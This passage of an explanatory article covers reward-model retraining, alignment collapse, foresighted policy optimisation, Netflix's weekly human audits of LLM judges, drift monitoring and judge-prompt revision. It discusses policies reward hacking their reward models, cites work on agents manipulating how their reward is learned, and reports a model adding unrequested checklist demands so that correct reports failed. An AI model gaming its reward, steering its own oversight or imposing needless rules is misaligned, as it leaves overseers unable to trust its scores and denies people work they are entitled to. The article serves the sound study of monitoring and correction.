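where π_now and π_old are the probabilities that the current and original policies give to each answer. The probability that a person prefers A to B is the same whichever policy wrote them, so it cancels, and the old label remains valid. With unlimited old data, minimising the weighted loss would give the best reward model for the current policy's outputs.

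With limited data, a single pair can outweigh the rest of the dataset. If both answers have 50 tokens and each token is now 1.2 times as likely, the pair gets a weight of about 83 million. To flatten the weights, the researchers replaced π_old in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current probability, which caps the weight at 10, and then raised the result to the power of 0.001. No pair can then have a weight above about 1.002, and a pair whose probability has fallen by a factor of e²⁰⁰ still has a weight of about 0.82. The version they tested was therefore a mild correction that mostly reduced the influence of outdated pairs, and the guarantee for unlimited data does not apply to it.

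Even so, the full method produced better policies. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and, each time, reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model, standing in for the auditor, preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Model and task | Standard training | Reward model retrained twice |
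|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over several seeds. The gains were large for summaries and small for chat, and training took about 19% longer. In a longer run, the third retraining added 2.7 percentage points and the fourth added only 0.5. Wolf and colleagues found a similar plateau with new labels.

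Much of the gain probably came from moving the KL reference point rather than from the weights. In a single-seed test on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and moving only the reference point won 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining third could come from the weights or from training a fresh reward model on the same data. Retraining with every weight set to 1 would separate the two, but the researchers did not report that test. In a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that moving the reference point guides the policy towards outputs on which the existing reward model is more accurate.

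Reweighting also cannot teach the reward model to reject a new hack if none of the old labelled answers contains it. The formula is still defined in that case, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability.

Other ways of avoiding new labels share this weakness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates a small part of the reward model at each training step. The training pairs are the answers that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest, so if a hack scores highest, the update treats it as the better answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and reduces the influence of answers for which a slight change to the reward model's final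 layer would reverse the direction of training. This helps with fragile scores, but a hack whose high score survives such changes still gets nearly full weight.

### Small models and a consistent auditor

These experiments are good evidence that retraining can work, but weaker evidence of how much it would help a commercial developer. A 70-million-parameter reward model trained on 1,000 labels is easy to exploit, so the first round left a lot of room for improvement. A developer starting with hundreds of thousands of labels would probably see a less severe collapse and benefit less from retraining. But a more capable policy might find hacks that a 410-million-parameter model could not.

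The stand-in auditors were also unrealistically consistent. In the off-policy experiments, the answer with the higher true score always won, however small its lead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that leads by 0.2 points should win only about 55% of the time, and real labellers often disagree about close pairs. Wolf and colleagues also don't mention any noise in their labels.

Random mistakes in the labels would probably strengthen the case for pooling, since a larger dataset averages them out, but a change of standard would weaken it. If a developer decides in March that answers should be shorter, labels from January train the reward model on the old preference, and pooling gives them the same weight as the new ones. Neither experiment included such a change, so the results don't show when a developer should start discarding old verdicts.

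As in the DeepMind experiment, the model that supplied the labels also graded the final policies, so neither experiment could detect errors in the auditor's judgment. The off-policy experiment included a test with GPT-4.1 nano in place of the usual auditor, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. But GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and graded the policies in that test, so the result shows that the method works with a different auditor but does not test whether either auditor judged correctly.

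More recent work suggests that retraining leaves some hacks in place. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing while a language model periodically looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and wrote penalties for them. The penalties still helped after the team retrained the reward model on those habits. Retraining can even reinforce an error when the policy's better answers share a bad habit. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested a 7-billion-parameter policy with this pattern. They pooled labels and restarted the policy each round, and the habit spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. The fifth round largely suppressed it, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

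## A model that shapes the data its reward model learns from

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation shrinks as a developer keeps retraining the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe conditions under which the loop instead settles on poor outputs, even though every label is correct. They trace the problem to the policy generating the answers that its reward model will learn from next, an influence that ordinary training ignores.

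### The policy's full gradient

The paper treats repeated retraining as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, leads by producing outputs. The reward model, with parameters φ, follows by retraining on feedback about them. The policy's objective is

J(θ, φ) = average of r_φ(x, y) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where r_φ(x, y) is the score for output y to prompt x, and the average runs over the policy's own outputs. The reward model minimises

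L(θ, φ) = average of ½(r_φ(x, y) − U(x, y))² + Ω(φ)

where U is the output's true utility and Ω is a penalty on large parameters. This average also runs over the policy's outputs, so the best reward model depends on the policy. Calling that best response φ*(θ), the policy's full objective is

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

A change to the policy therefore has two effects. It changes which outputs the reward model scores, and it changes the scoring rule, because the reward model will retrain on different outputs. The chain rule separates them:

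dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the usual policy gradient. The other is what Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term.

To calculate dφ*/dθ, they use the fact that L has zero slope at its minimum, so ∇_φ L(θ, φ*(θ)) = 0 for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives

H (dφ*/dθ) + ∇²_φθ L = 0, and so dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ ∇²_φθ L

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how L curves as φ changes. The policy affects L only by making some outputs more likely and others less, which allows the same quantity to be written as an average over outputs:

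dφ*/dθ = average of I(x, y) (∇_θ log π_θ(y|x))ᵀ, with I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(x, y; φ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on a single output. The influence function I measures how far the reward model's parameters would move if this output counted slightly more in the training data.

Finally, let ḡ be the average of ∇_φ r_φ(x, y), the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average score fastest. Putting the pieces together, the full gradient equals an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward:

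r̃(x, y) = r_φ*(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

The term in angle brackets is positive if training on the output would raise the policy's average score and negative if it would lower it.

The extra term can improve a policy even when the reward model gives every output the same score, φ. If Ω is left out, retraining sets φ* to the average true utility of the policy's outputs. The usual gradient is zero because no output scores higher than any other. But ḡ = 1, H = 1 and I(x, y) = U(x, y) − φ*, so the effective reward in the full gradient is φ* + U(x, y) − φ* = U(x, y), the true utility.

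The same reasoning applies to any reward model that trains on squared error and can freely shift all its scores up or down. Retraining makes its average score on the policy's outputs match their average true utility. Apart from the KL penalty, maximising the score *after* retraining is then the same as maximising true utility.

### Why ordinary training leaves out the steering term

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms hold φ fixed while they update θ, so they treat dφ*/dθ as zero. Including the term would require inverting H, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a reward model with a billion parameters, and knowing the true utility of outputs that nobody has labelled.

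Without the steering term, an overrated output receives its full score, even though retraining on it would lower that score. Gauthier and colleagues write each score as true utility plus an error, and point out that the policy gradient follows both. Training therefore moves the policy towards outputs with large positive errors. Retraining corrects those errors, but by then the policy has shifted to outputs with other errors. They call the resulting failure to reach the well-aligned solution "alignment collapse".

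The paper also says that retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits. This claim needs some care, because a correct label on an overrated output lowers its score. Errors persist only if the reward model cannot fit that output without getting others wrong, later training undoes earlier corrections, or the training data lacks the outputs that would expose the mistake.

### Would accurate audits break the loop?

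The feedback in the derivation is perfect, with no noise, labeller bias or shortage of labels. The reward model learns from U(x, y), averaged over everything the policy might write. In a version for comparisons, it learns from P*(y ≻ y′ | x), the exact probability that a person prefers y to y′, rather than from one person's choice. Collapse therefore doesn't depend on poor auditing, and better verdicts on the policy's outputs may not fix it.

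Gauthier and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Each output y is a list of numbers, the reward model scores it by the weighted sum w·y, and a penalty of (β/2)‖y‖² replaces the KL penalty. The highest-scoring output is then y = w/β, which points in the same direction as the weights. A label on that output can only change the weights along that direction, so they grow or shrink without changing direction. Without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), the weights stop changing when the score equals the true utility.

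An auditor who checked every output at that point would find no error, yet the output can be far from the best one. With the settings of the paper's linear experiment and a typical random start, the formula gives about 3.9 for both the score and the true utility, when the maximum is 10. The audit data lacks information about outputs that the policy doesn't produce. Selective labels cause a similar gap, but here the policy's training determines which outputs can be labeled, even if the auditor checks everything.

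Real policies vary their outputs, which gives the reward model more to learn from. In a second experiment, outputs are lists of ten numbers with a little random variation. One target output has the highest true utility, 10. The reward model is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy takes 15 training steps, and the reward model then receives five new outputs with exact labels and trains on the latest 50 outputs. The policy first approaches the target and then drifts away.

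With labels of the same quality, widening the reward model's layers to 256 units almost eliminated the collapse, and so did keeping the whole history of labelled outputs. Enlarging the memory from 50 outputs to 500 did not reliably help. Accurate audits can therefore break the loop if the reward model has the capacity to learn from them and the developer keeps the old verdicts.

This also explains much of the difference from Wolf and colleagues' more encouraging results. Their reward models learned from at least 1,000 labels, whereas a memory of 50 outputs covers only the last ten iterations. A developer who periodically retrains a large reward model on all past labels is working under very different conditions from those that produced collapse. Continuous updating, as in Google DeepMind's experiment with 64 choices at a time, is closer to those conditions, though the reward model in that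 experiment was much larger.

Training can also be unstable without a separate reward model, even when the feedback is exact. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that learns directly from comparisons, assuming that the true preference probabilities are known. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, large updates on the policy's own answers can make it oscillate indefinitely. If preferences form a consistent ranking, the policy can concentrate almost entirely on a few answers. This reduces the variety of its answers but not their quality, so it is a milder failure than the one Gauthier and colleagues describe. Making smaller updates and using comparisons from sources other than the current policy reduce both risks.

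### Foresighted policy optimisation

The remedy in Gauthier and colleagues' paper is to put the steering term back. Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds γ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩ to each output's reward, where γ sets the strength of the correction. To avoid inverting the Hessian, the researchers make three approximations:

- They replace H with the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction.
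- They replace ḡ, an average over all outputs, with the gradient for the output in question.
- They use the reward model's current parameters instead of its best response.

For squared error, the correction becomes

−(r_φ(x, y) − U(x, y)) × ‖∇_φ r_φ(x, y)‖²

This estimates how much training on an output would change that output's own score. Suppose the reward model gives 7 points to an answer whose true utility is 4, the squared gradient is 100, and γ is 0.005. The correction is −0.005 × 3 × 100 = −1.5, so the policy receives 5.5 points. With a squared gradient of 200, it would receive 4, the true utility.

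This "relaxed" version works well in both controlled experiments. In the linear one, outputs have 50 numbers, only three of which affect true utility. Ordinary training increasingly exploits the other 47 and true utility falls, while FPO ends close to the best output. FPO also does so with the neural-network reward model, across five random seeds. However, its formula contains U, so it uses the true utility of outputs during training, which ordinary training does not. In effect, FPO replaces part of the proxy's score with an audit verdict on every output. We should expect this to help, but few developers could afford that many audits.

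A "lookahead" version needs no extra verdicts. It estimates the correction from the reward model's last update:

r_φₜ(x, y) − r_φₜ₋₁(x, y)

If the update lowered an answer's score from 7 to 6.5, the correction is −0.5 × γ, on the assumption that the reward model still overrates that answer.

### The test with Llama

The researchers tested both versions on a language model by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. The reward model then learned from a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. Only the reward model's final layer was trainable, which limited how much training could correct it.

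Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common falsehoods. The last column leaves out ties.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
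| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

General knowledge did not suffer: all three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

The relaxed version's lead is large but hard to interpret. It chose each answer using verdicts on all eight candidates, whereas ordinary training updated the reward model with one verdict per prompt. The experiment did not test what ordinary training could have achieved with the other 3,500 verdicts. Some of the wins may also reflect caution. The judge was told to penalise confident falsehoods, and the relaxed model sometimes declined to answer. It could not name the United Arab Emirates from a description that the ordinary model recognised.

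The lookahead version is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, so the difference could be partly due to chance. The evidence for the estimate behind the method is stronger. The estimate had the same sign as the reward model's true error in 93% of cases, and in more than 99% when the error was larger than the median.

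A frozen copy of the same Llama model, rather than people, supplied the preferences, rating each answer by how predictable the text was to the model. The final grader was a different model, unlike in the DeepMind and Wolf experiments. But the result gives little evidence of how FPO would work with human verdicts, which can be wrong in ways that a policy can learn to cause.

Foresight could make that problem worse. If fallible verdicts replace U in the derivation, the full gradient pushes the policy towards whatever auditors approve of, including what they approve of by mistake. Ordinary retraining does the same, but only after the reward model has learned the mistake. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent that can influence how its reward is learned may manipulate that process, even when doing so is certain to lower its reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced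 Distributional Shift* (2020) describes short-sighted training as a way to hide such incentives from a learner. FPO's approximations consider only an output's effect on its own score after one update, so they leave little room for long-term manipulation. But they would still favour an answer that auditors overrate and the reward model does not.

### When repeated retraining settles

Wolf and colleagues applied the theory of performative prediction to reward models. The theory gives a precise condition under which retraining converges. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model.

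Let D(φ) be the distribution of data that results from using model φ. The theory measures its sensitivity by the smallest ε for which

W₁(D(φ), D(φ′)) ≤ ε‖φ − φ′‖

for every pair of models. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The guarantee also requires a loss that curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, and whose slope changes at a rate of at most β. (These are not the β and γ of the previous formulas.) Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

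ε < γ/β

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

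Training a policy to raise its score tends to make ε large, as with the bulleted answers that beat plain paragraphs by 0.01 points. The size of ε depends on the KL penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score ÷ KL coefficient). If the two styles start out equally likely, a policy trained with a coefficient of 0.1 picks bullets 52.5% of the time, and one trained with a coefficient of 0.001 picks them 99.995% of the time. A stronger KL penalty makes the loop more stable but limits how much the policy can improve.

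Neural reward models can also violate the curvature requirement. Gauthier and colleagues' derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but when they measured their small network's loss at 81 points during training, it curved downwards in at least one direction at every point. The derivation therefore applies to that network only approximately.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) fit each new model to the whole history and then choose at random among the models produced so far. For losses with enough upward curvature, this mixture becomes stable however strongly the data respond to the model. In the example with alternating forecasts, training on the whole history brings the forecast close to ½. The result is consistent with Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, in which training on the full history also helped,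 although they used the latest model rather than a random one.

Retraining can converge to a stable but poor model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which it converges to the model with the highest possible loss on its own data. A reward model can even reach the lowest possible loss while the policy's outputs are poor, because the loss measures how accurately the reward model scores outputs, not how good they are. In the linear example without weight decay, the reward model ends with zero loss while the policy's output is worth 3.9 out of 10. To notice this, a developer would need auditors to compare the policy's answers with answers from other sources, such as people, other models or earlier versions of the policy.

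## Netflix's weekly human review of an automated judge

People at Netflix audit its automated judges every week, and the company corrects the judges by rewriting their instructions rather than retraining their weights. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The judges evaluate short, machine-written explanations that accompany recommended titles, such as one calling a film a heartfelt holiday romance much like *My Secret Santa*. During a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far too many for people to read.

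Three language-model judges screen the explanations. Each checks one criterion that every explanation must meet and returns "pass" or "fail" with a reason. Netflix keeps the criteria confidential. If an explanation fails, the generator receives the judge's reason and writes another draft, up to three times. The system drops an explanation that still fails. More than 75% of explanations eventually pass.

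The generator's weights never change in this loop, but each new draft is another chance for a bad one to pass the judge. Suppose the judge passes 5% of bad drafts and its mistakes on successive drafts are independent. If all four drafts are bad, the chance that one of them passes is 19%.

### How verdicts rewrite the criteria

Netflix began with about 900 explanations that people had labelled pass or fail. Experts wrote some with a known fault, a language model generated borderline ones, and the rest came from the explanation system before its launch. About 54% failed, a much higher share than in live output, because the tuning method learns from failures. Raters also wrote a reason for every fail.

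Netflix tunes each judge's criterion in a loop:

1. The judge evaluates the labelled examples under the current criterion.
2. A "meta-judge", also a language model, takes the examples that both the judge and the rater failed, and decides whether their reasons match.
3. Another language model rewrites the criterion. It sees the examples on which judge and rater disagreed, plus those they both failed for different reasons.
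4. After several rounds, Netflix keeps the version with the best score on a separate set of examples.

The score is 3 × specificity + recall + reasoning agreement. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of good explanations that pass. Reasoning agreement is a stricter version of specificity that counts a bad explanation as rejected only if the judge's reason matches the rater's. Specificity counts triple because a bad explanation that passes reaches members, while a good one that fails is usually just redrafted.

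The judge's reasons matter because the generator uses them to revise its explanations. Suppose a human rater fails an explanation for giving away a plot twist, but the judge fails it because the two films it compares are not alike. Tuning on labels alone would count this as a success because the verdicts match, but the generator would change the comparison and leave the spoiler in.

Kong and colleagues compared their method with an otherwise identical loop that used only the pass and fail labels, repeating the test on eight random splits of the data. On one criterion, using reasons raised specificity more than labels alone, but lowered recall. On another, the original wording already scored close to the maximum, and the methods tied. On the last, every label-only rewrite made specificity and reasoning agreement much worse, so that loop kept roughly the original wording, while the loop with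 reasons improved both measures. The experiment supports collecting reasons along with verdicts, at least where a criterion has room to improve. It did not test other published methods for optimising prompts.

The comparison also relies on the meta-judge, which supplies both the training signal and one of the three measures. Raters checked 300 of its decisions and agreed with 98.6% of them. But deciding whether two reasons match is easier than judging an explanation, so this figure is weak evidence of the main judges' accuracy.

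### The weekly audit and its alarm

Each week, Netflix draws about 300 explanations for human review. The sample includes explanations that passed immediately, passed after revision, or were dropped, so raters can find both bad explanations that passed and good ones that were dropped. It also includes extra explanations for new titles, which are most likely to contain material unfamiliar to the judges. The sample's raw error rate is therefore not the error rate across all explanations, unless Netflix reweights the groups. At least three raters review each explanation, and their majority verdict becomes the reference answer. Netflix adds the new verdicts to the examples it uses for tuning.

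It then scores the judge and each rater against the majority verdicts. An alarm fires if

judge's score < raters' mean − 2 × raters' standard deviation

on specificity, recall or reasoning agreement, either in the whole sample or among new titles alone. If three raters score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84, their mean is 0.88 and their standard deviation is 0.04, so the bar is 0.80. If they score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, the mean is 0.94, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the bar is 0.92. A judge that scored 0.85 both times would pass in the first week and set off the alarm in the second.

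Kong and colleagues let the bar move deliberately, arguing that raters disagree more on a harder sample, which widens the band and avoids penalising the judge for cases that people also find hard. But the standard deviation is taken over the raters' total scores, which can match even when the raters disagree on many cases. If each of three raters is the odd one out on 30 of 300 cases, they disagree on 90 cases, yet all score 0.90. The standard deviation is then zero and the bar is 0.90, with no allowance for difficulty.

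Three raters also give a very noisy estimate of the spread. If rater scores follow a bell curve with a true standard deviation of 0.04, the standard deviation measured from three raters will fall between 0.006 and 0.077 in 95% of weeks. With a mean of 0.88, that puts the bar between 0.73 and 0.87. A judge whose scores followed the same curve as the raters' would set off a false alarm about 11% of the time on each measure, compared with 2.3% if Netflix knew the true mean and spread. In other weeks the bar would be low enough to hide a serious decline. More raters would help with both problems.

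The comparison also favours the raters, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority verdict. An equally accurate judge can therefore look worse than the raters it is replacing. If three raters and a judge are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a rater matches the majority 91% of the time and the judge 88%. If all four are right 80% of the time, the figures are 84% and 74%.

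*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) removes this advantage by leaving out one rater at a time. It compares the judge and the omitted rater with the remaining raters, and counts how often each is at least as close to them as the other is. The judge passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the raters, after an allowance for its lower cost. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 cases.

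It also needs the same raters to label every case, which is awkward for a weekly audit. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. The test repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each case, replaces one label with the judge's, and measures the change in the panel's agreement. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay reliably above 0.56. This margin does depend on how much people disagree about individual cases. About 100 cases are often enough, so Netflix's weekly sample would usually be large enough. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges with a standard prompt passed in only 71 of 201 pairings.

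### Five weeks without an alarm

Netflix's judges stayed above the threshold on every measure throughout the five-week test, including on new titles. An alarm would have restarted the tuning loop with the latest verdicts. A person would then have had to approve the new criteria before they went live, and Netflix would have kept the old version in case it needed to roll back. Because no alarm fired, Netflix has run this process only offline.

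The reviewers still found faults that the agreement scores did not show. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently they made a claim. Others compared stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. Still others met all three criteria but were confusing or odd. A judge and a rater who apply the same incomplete criteria can agree perfectly about such an explanation, so their agreement score will not show that the criteria are incomplete.

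When a fault recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, which raters and judges share, and the company re-tunes the affected judges. The revision makes some earlier verdicts obsolete, and Kong and colleagues do not say whether Netflix relabels those examples.

Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more unfamiliar content and had 0.3% more sessions that ended in playing something than members who saw none. This supports the feature as a whole, but the test does not show how much the audits contributed, because it had no group whose explanations came from unaudited judges.

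### Did the judge change, or the system?

The share of first drafts that pass may fall because the generator has got worse or because the judge has become stricter, which can happen when a provider updates the model behind the judge without notice. Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall as a sign that the generator has got worse.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with human labels that never change. The current judge regularly re-scores these outputs. Product changes cannot affect them, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

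Scores vary by chance, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when a shift is large enough to matter. A common approach is to run a standard significance test on the most recent scores every time a new one arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as tests are repeated. In Li's simulations, this approach raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

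Li instead uses a sequential test, which remains valid however often the developer looks at it. It works like a series of fair bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, the stake is multiplied by

1 + λ(q − g), where g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

Scores run from 0 to 1, q is the average value of g before monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler sets using only earlier results. If the judge has not changed, g averages q, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%. If g has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40 and λ is 1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.10, and the stake passes 100 at the 49th anchor. Li ran ten such bets, covering harsher and more lenient scoring on five qualities, so the total chance of a false alarm was at most 10%.

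A second set of bets tests whether the quality of the product's outputs, as scored by the same judge, has fallen. If only this test raises an alarm, Li's method waits for another 300 outputs. It attributes the alarm to the judge if the anchors also trigger one in that time, and to the product otherwise. The table shows the results on a dataset of chatbot answers, with 60 runs per row. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth output, and Li made the judge stricter by changing its prompt.

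| What really changed | Verdict: nothing | Verdict: system | Verdict: judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System got worse | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Judge became stricter | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 |

The method rarely reported a change in the judge as a change in the system, but it missed 17 of the 60 declines in the system. When both had changed, it usually reported only the change in the judge. Li intended this, because scores from a changed judge are not good evidence about the system, so the developer has to check the system again after fixing the judge.

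Detecting subtle changes requires many anchors. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 anchors, typically after about 500 outputs. With 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4. Compared with having the stronger judge score every output, the full set-up cost about 64% as much, and a version that cost 21% as much missed most declines in the system.

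An anchor set cannot replace fresh audits. If a policy learns to write a new kind of bad answer that the judge accepts, the judge's scores on the anchors stay the same. Li's other monitor would miss the problem too, because it relies on the same judge. The anchors also become outdated if the developer's standards change, as happened when Netflix revised its guidelines. A developer can reduce both risks by auditing new outputs every week and periodically relabelling the anchors.

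### Revising a judge without breaking it

Netflix has not yet re-tuned a live judge in response to an alarm, but Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) simulated the process in *PromptOps*. Their framework separates four decisions: when to revise a judge's prompt, which method to use, which past verdicts to learn from, and what to change. They tested it on streams of 500 turns from shopping chatbot conversations, using existing 1-to-5 human ratings as immediate and reliable feedback. They abruptly changed the mix of cases after turn 214.

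By the end of the repeated revisions, all twelve combinations of judge and revision method typically had a lower error than the same judge with its original prompt. But the prompts had also become specialised. In one set of runs, GPT-5.4 nano's error before the change was 55% lower with revised scoring criteria than with the original prompt. Just after the change, it was 78% *higher*. The next scheduled revision increased the error to about twice that of the original prompt. The judge recovered only after another revision, finishing with 36% less error than with the original prompt.

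The choice of test cases may explain the delay. By default, PromptOps writes new prompts using the latest batch of feedback and selects among them by testing on the previous batch. At the first revision after the change, the previous batch contained only cases from before the change, so the selection favoured prompts suited to the old mix. A developer responding to an alarm should include recent verdicts in both the test cases and the training examples.

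Revising sooner also helped. On another type of stream, the same method's error over the whole stream fell from 0.53 to 0.47 points when Kleinkop and colleagues triggered revisions based on the average error over the last 20 turns instead of a fixed schedule. This required more frequent revisions and human feedback on every turn, whereas Netflix's raters see only a small fraction of its explanations.

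A revision can lower a judge's average error even if it breaks cases the judge used to handle well. Kleinkop and colleagues mention this risk but do not measure it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses a suitable measure, the negative flip rate, which is the share of previously correct cases that a new model version gets wrong. If a judge gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a revision fixes 15 cases and breaks 10, accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, with a negative flip rate of 10 in 80, or 12.5%.

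The damage can be much greater when a model revises a judge's criteria without human verdicts. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) studied judges that pass a security report only if it meets every item on a checklist. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review a good, hand-written checklist for gaps and ambiguities. After four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen from 97% to 6%. The model had added demands that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing each problem. Even small errors add up under this kind of checklist. If ten items each wrongly failed 5% of good reports, and the errors were independent, together they would fail about 40% of them.

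Human labels had the opposite effect. One revision of a poor checklist written by the model, based on 36 labelled reports, raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to about 80%. Further review without labels then undid some of the improvement. The model deleted a broad item on whether the report had missed any other real weakness, calling it vague. The share of unexpected omissions that the judge caught fell from 100% to 25% in one series of revisions and to 8% in another. Netflix's loop is closer to the revision that used labels, because the model that rewrites its criteria receives human verdicts and the reasons for them in every round.

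Agreement between automated judges can't replace human verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the parts of a judge's criteria on which models differed increased agreement among the models, but not between the models and people.

One safeguard is to re-test each revision on a fixed set of labelled cases. Asgari and colleagues found that this blocked most harmful changes, but it once accepted a revision that changed no verdicts on the test cases yet cut the share of correct reports that passed on other cases from 96% to 71%. The most reliable safeguard they tried also protected every item that came from people or human labels, and blocked new items that failed a correct report. It kept nine of ten series of revisions within five percentage points of their starting quality.

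A very strict safeguard can also reject good revisions. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) studied prompts for answering questions and accepted a new prompt only if it caused no net increase in violations of any other requirement. On one dataset, this rule rejected all 21 improved prompts. In three runs, even the original prompt failed when tested against itself, because one or two answers had changed by chance. Most of the apparent harm from the new prompts came from a length limit that cut off responses before the answer appeared, and that harm disappeared when the researchers raised the limit. A developer should therefore measure how much results vary between identical runs, and read some of the failures, before rejecting a revision.

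Rare faults are the hardest to protect against, because a test set may contain no example of them. Asgari and colleagues recommend keeping at least two labelled examples of each. If a fault appears in one explanation in a thousand, weekly random samples of 300 would take about seven weeks on average to include two. Netflix's experts avoid the wait by writing examples themselves, but they can do this only for faults that someone has already thought of.

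## Tax audits and the bias in which cases get checked

Netflix's raters see explanations that the judges passed as well as ones they rejected. Many organisations check only the cases that an automated system has flagged, because they expect to find problems there. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has dealt with the drawbacks of this for decades. It uses computer scores to decide which tax returns to audit, and it uses the results of some audits to update the scores.

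### How the IRS chooses returns

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) counts about 148 million individual returns for tax year 2014. The IRS chose roughly 780,000 of them, or one in 190, for operational audits, which aim to recover unpaid tax. One of its long-running scoring systems is the Discriminant Function, or DIF. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes DIF as a modified linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of a return's entries that best separates returns needing a large correction from the rest. The IRS is more likely to audit returns with higher scores.

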